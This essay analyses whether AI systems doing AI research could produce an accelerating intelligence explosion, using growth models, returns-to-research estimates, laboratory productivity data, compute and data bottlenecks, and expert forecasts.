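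A cleaner estimate would need two models that differed only in training compute, offered at the same time to similar customers, with enough capacity to serve everyone. The difference in what customers would pay, after subtracting each model's running costs, would show what the extra training was worth to the developer.

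## AI systems that do AI research

Revenue from a better model can help pay to train its successor, and the model can also do some of the research. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But if ability rises only with the logarithm of compute, each round of self-improvement might add less than the one before.

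### The case for a fizzle

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) stated the sceptical argument before rejecting it. The argument is that linear gains on most interesting problems take exponentially more computation, so a system that spends an amount of work w on improving itself gets back only log(w). If it adds that gain to its budget and tries again, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With 1,000 units of work and natural logarithms, the returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so self-improvement has stalled by the third round.

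This calculation treats each improvement as adding a small amount of compute to a fixed budget, but better algorithms usually multiply the budget. An algorithm that needs 10% less compute for the same result saves 10% of the compute budget, however large it is. Self-improvement will die out only if the difficulty of finding further improvements also grows faster than the system's ability to find them.

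Yudkowsky compares AI systems that do AI research to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. For AI, k would be the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. The sceptic thinks k is well below 1, and Yudkowsky thinks it could be well above 1.

### Chess, chips and brains

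A system that can rewrite its own code isn't limited to the gains from extra hardware. Yudkowsky accepts that a fixed chess program gains Elo only linearly as its computing power grows exponentially, but programmers also improved the programs. By his figures, Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 on a computer that performed 11.8 billion operations a second, and the later engine Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3,202 on one that performed 2.4 billion, about a fifth as many. The ratings come from different pools, so the gap of roughly 500 points is only approximate. At 70 Elo per doubling of compute, an unchanged program would need about 140 times the compute to gain that much.

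His second example is computer chips. Intel's spending on developing each new generation grew exponentially, but computing power grew even faster. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if the engineers ran on the chips they were designing. If engineers working at a constant speed double the speed of chips every 18 months, then engineers who think twice as fast should need 9 months for the next doubling, and 4.5 for the one after. If this pattern continued, chips would become infinitely fast after 36 months.

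He doesn't believe those numbers, but he thinks a trend that depends on human researchers should bend upwards once the researchers speed up. The calculation leaves out the growing number of engineers, which helped sustain the original trend. Correcting for this would weaken the acceleration but needn't remove it, since computing power grew faster than research spending.

His main evidence is the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had brought little benefit, the brain would have shrunk as it became more efficient. It grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Evolution also couldn't use a cleverer brain to search for the next mutation, whereas an AI system could use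 each improvement to look for more.

This is much weaker evidence than the chess results. Reproductive success is an indirect measure of ability, and a problem that was easy for evolution may be hard for engineers. By letting humans accumulate knowledge, language may also have given them a large advantage that no later species or machine could repeat. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only just past the threshold for this advantage, with most of the benefit still to come.

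The economist Robin Hanson, who debated AI self-improvement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, distrusted Yudkowsky's untested abstractions. He preferred to extrapolate from earlier jumps in economic growth, such as those that followed farming and industry. Yudkowsky conceded that his own approach gave only vague, qualitative predictions. He also thought the historical cases differed too much for any single law to cover them all, which counts against assuming a logarithmic law for self-improvement as much as against assuming an explosive one.

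### One logarithm, several outcomes

To see the disagreement in a minimal model, let E be effective compute and let ability, I, be its natural logarithm. Suppose hardware is fixed, so E grows only when research produces better algorithms.

If the percentage growth in E each year is proportional to ability, then

(1/E) × dE/dt = s × I

The left side is the rate of change of log E, which is dI/dt. Ability therefore grows exponentially, despite the logarithmic return. It eventually passes any given level but remains finite at every date.

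Research might respond more strongly to E than this, and it might also get harder. Suppose research speed rises as E^a while difficulty rises as E^b. Then

(1/E) × dE/dt = c × E^(a−b)

Each doubling of E now takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. The table sets the first doubling at 12 months in every case. The first row also assumes that ability starts at the equivalent of ten doublings.

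| Growth rate of E | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Time for ten doublings | Does E become infinite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| proportional to ability | 8.7 months | 6.5 months | 7.3 years | never |
| a − b = 0.5 | 3 months | 0.5 months | 3.3 years | after 3.4 years |
| a = b | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | never |
| a − b = −0.5 | 4 years | 23 years | 75 years | never |

Every doubling adds the same amount to ability in all four rows, so the logarithmic return is identical. Progress nevertheless ranges from explosive to almost stationary. (A real system would reach physical limits long before infinity.)

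Since E^a equals e^(aI), research speed in the last three rows rises exponentially with ability. The sceptic therefore needs to show that an extra point of ability adds too little research to offset the extra difficulty. In his posts for Princeton CITP, Felten in effect assumed that difficulty rises in proportion to E while research speed rises only with the logarithm of E, so his curve was barely steeper than a straight line.

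### Returns to research effort

Economists have a standard way to measure how quickly research gets harder. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey methods for fitting a formula from the economist Charles Jones. If A is the efficiency of a technology and R is the research effort that goes into it, then

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research effort. In the long run, doubling research effort multiplies A by 2^r.

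Now suppose AI systems do all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers. If doubling the efficiency of the software lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, R is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). This is the minimal model with λ and β in place of a and b. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

When A and R both grow steadily, r is roughly the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Productivity in the whole American economy grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. Erdil and colleagues' fit gives about 0.25. With an r of 0.25, doubling productivity takes 16 times as much research effort.

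The data are only weak evidence that research effort matters. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. As a result, 67 years of records provide only about as much information for estimating λ and β separately as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, at the usual confidence level, that λ is zero, which would mean the extra researchers contributed nothing.

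Software is a closer comparison to AI than the economy as a whole, and the chess engine Stockfish has unusually good records. Erdil and colleagues convert a gain of D Elo points into an efficiency factor of e^(D/143), so a 99-point gain counts as halving the compute needed for the same strength. They also have to allow for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network.

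That conversion is a weak point, because the Elo that Stockfish gains from a doubling varies so much with the time limit and the openings. In the slower tests on balanced openings, version 17 led version 14 by 72 Elo, which the formula would convert to a 1.65-fold gain in efficiency. But the project's direct comparison found that version 14 needed about 16 times as much time to match version 17 in slower games. On a logarithmic scale, a 16-fold gain is more than five times as large as a 1.65-fold gain, so using it would raise the estimate of r for that period by the same factor.

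Research effort is just as hard to define. It could include only the people who work on the leading chess engines or everyone who writes game-playing programs, and it should arguably include the computers that run the test games. In a young field, a narrow count usually grows much faster than a broad one, so using the narrow count lowers the estimate of r.

A 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examines the same question for AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the report and Erdil's survey as evidence that past software progress would not have sustained an acceleration without AI's help. In the Jones formula, β is then above zero, meaning that ideas get harder to find. This evidence doesn't settle whether r is above 1, the condition that matters once AI systems do the research.

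### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by a METR researcher, published their estimate in September 2026. They define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. They treat this as a weaker claim than an intelligence explosion, in which ability would become infinite in finite time.

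The strength of the feedback is the product of three numbers, and it has to exceed 1:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% of growth in research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score that combines many benchmarks
- the index points gained from better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 for each unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute, or about 4.5 per doubling

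The logarithmic return is 6.5, so the feedback would sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

The choice of scale doesn't affect the answer. If Epoch doubled every score, each doubling of effective compute would add nine points instead of 4.5, but each point would add half as much research effort in logarithmic terms, so the two changes would cancel out. Felten and his critics, by contrast, could reach opposite conclusions by choosing between Elo and its exponential.

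The middle number is the least certain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

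On these figures, the strength of the feedback is about 0.56. Although this is below 1, it would still make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without feedback, since 1/(1 − 0.56) is about 2.3. This assumes that training compute stays constant while research staff and other outside inputs grow steadily. If the outside inputs stopped growing, progress would gradually slow down.

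Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but this depends on their choice of inputs. They assume 3-fold algorithmic progress a year, while the estimates they cite range from 1.5-fold for the original training of small models to 10-fold for everything that goes into a model. A rate below 3-fold would make the feedback even weaker. The table compares 3-fold with 10-fold, keeping their assumption that research effort triples each year. It also includes the lower productivity gains that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

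| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Strength if they improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination exceeds 1, and both of its inputs are doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely an overestimate. Research effort has also probably more than tripled in the past year, because the laboratories now use far more AI in their research. Faster growth in effort would lower all of these figures.

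An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If each point keeps adding more research effort than the last, the strength could pass 1 even though the index still rises only logarithmically with compute.

### What the laboratories measure

Most of the evidence on AI's contribution to research comes from the companies that sell the models, and their measures are hard to compare.

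| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity | about 4 times | whether the estimates are accurate |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times | whether the extra code improves the models |
| Claude against human researchers in choosing what to do next | 64% wins in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | the rest of the research process |
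| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI for internal coding | 100-fold growth in six months | the starting share, and the results |

An eightfold increase in code produces a smaller increase in research, because coding is only part of a researcher's work. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, while the other half takes as long as before, the whole job takes 56% of the original time. The researcher then gets through about 1.8 times as much work.

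The 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo over the human researchers. This comparison tests judgement more directly than counting lines of code does, but choosing well between options is only one part of research. Anthropic and OpenAI have also reported that their models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on a well-defined optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. In Naam's figures for OpenAI's internal work, horizons grew more slowly than METR's chart implied, which is another reason not to treat benchmark gains as research gains.

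OpenAI's hundredfold growth in internal AI use shows that its staff find AI worth using, since those chips could have run experiments instead. But the growth alone doesn't show how much research compute goes to that use, because a hundredfold rise would bring the share to only 1% if it started at 0.01%, or to half if it started at 0.5%.

Cunningham and colleagues ask the laboratories to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. No public data exist on how much of it goes to running AI systems. The best evidence on how much a better model adds to research would come from a randomised trial in which some research teams had a stronger model than others.

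### Running out of compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of models, and the rest went to experiments and other development. If AI increased research labour tenfold without adding chips, the effect would depend on how well thinking can replace experiments.

If research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute, ten times the labour with the same compute gives about 3.2 times the output. If every idea instead needs a fixed amount of compute to test, and the chips are already fully occupied, ten times the labour adds nothing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine which case is closer to the truth from how laboratories responded to changes in wages and chip prices, but their results were inconclusive.

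Better algorithms may need more training compute, since many help large models most. As an extreme illustration, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 multiplies this measure of ability by ten, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until the developer gets more chips.

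Feedback can also be strong for a while and then stall. Suppose a model's training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would still need half the original compute, so overall efficiency could at most double. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

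Such a temporary surge would fit Ord's essay for Forethought. He thought AI systems might become able to improve themselves by the end of the decade and continue for several rounds before the process "tops out at some higher level". This was compatible with his pessimism about scaling, because developers might build systems capable of self-improvement before further scaling became too expensive.

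Data could be another bottleneck. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. If so, progress may depend on how quickly AI systems can produce useful data and practice tasks for their successors. This is easiest where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration is more likely to begin in a narrow set of skills, including those needed to improve algorithms, than across the whole economy.

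Revenue could relieve some of these shortages by paying for more chips and data. In a fuller version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues add this economic feedback to the feedback from research. The combined strength of the two could exceed 1 even if neither does alone, but the researchers haven't yet estimated it. They expect the economic feedback to work more slowly than the research feedback. Local opposition could slow it further, since it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

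### Delays between generations

A strength above 1 doesn't by itself mean that change will be sudden. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for the delay between an improvement in ability and the extra research it makes possible. Developers have to evaluate a new method, train a model with it and put that model to work before the next round can benefit.

Yudkowsky's nuclear example shows how much such delays can matter. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if the reaction had not depended on a small fraction of neutrons that emerged after a delay. Similarly, if each generation of AI made the next improvement 20% larger and a generation took six months, the improvements would take almost two years to double in size.

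If an AI system could improve its own algorithms within hours, without a new training run, the same 20% would lead to much faster growth. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to work this way, because a system would prefer quick changes to its own code over waiting years for new chips. This is harder for today's models because experiments and training require compute.

### Forecasts of an acceleration

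In a small METR study in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. People with strong forecasting records gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028.

These forecasts are about different events. A system could build its successor entirely by itself and still make slower progress each year, if its research didn't improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress could also triple in speed while people still did an essential part of the work.
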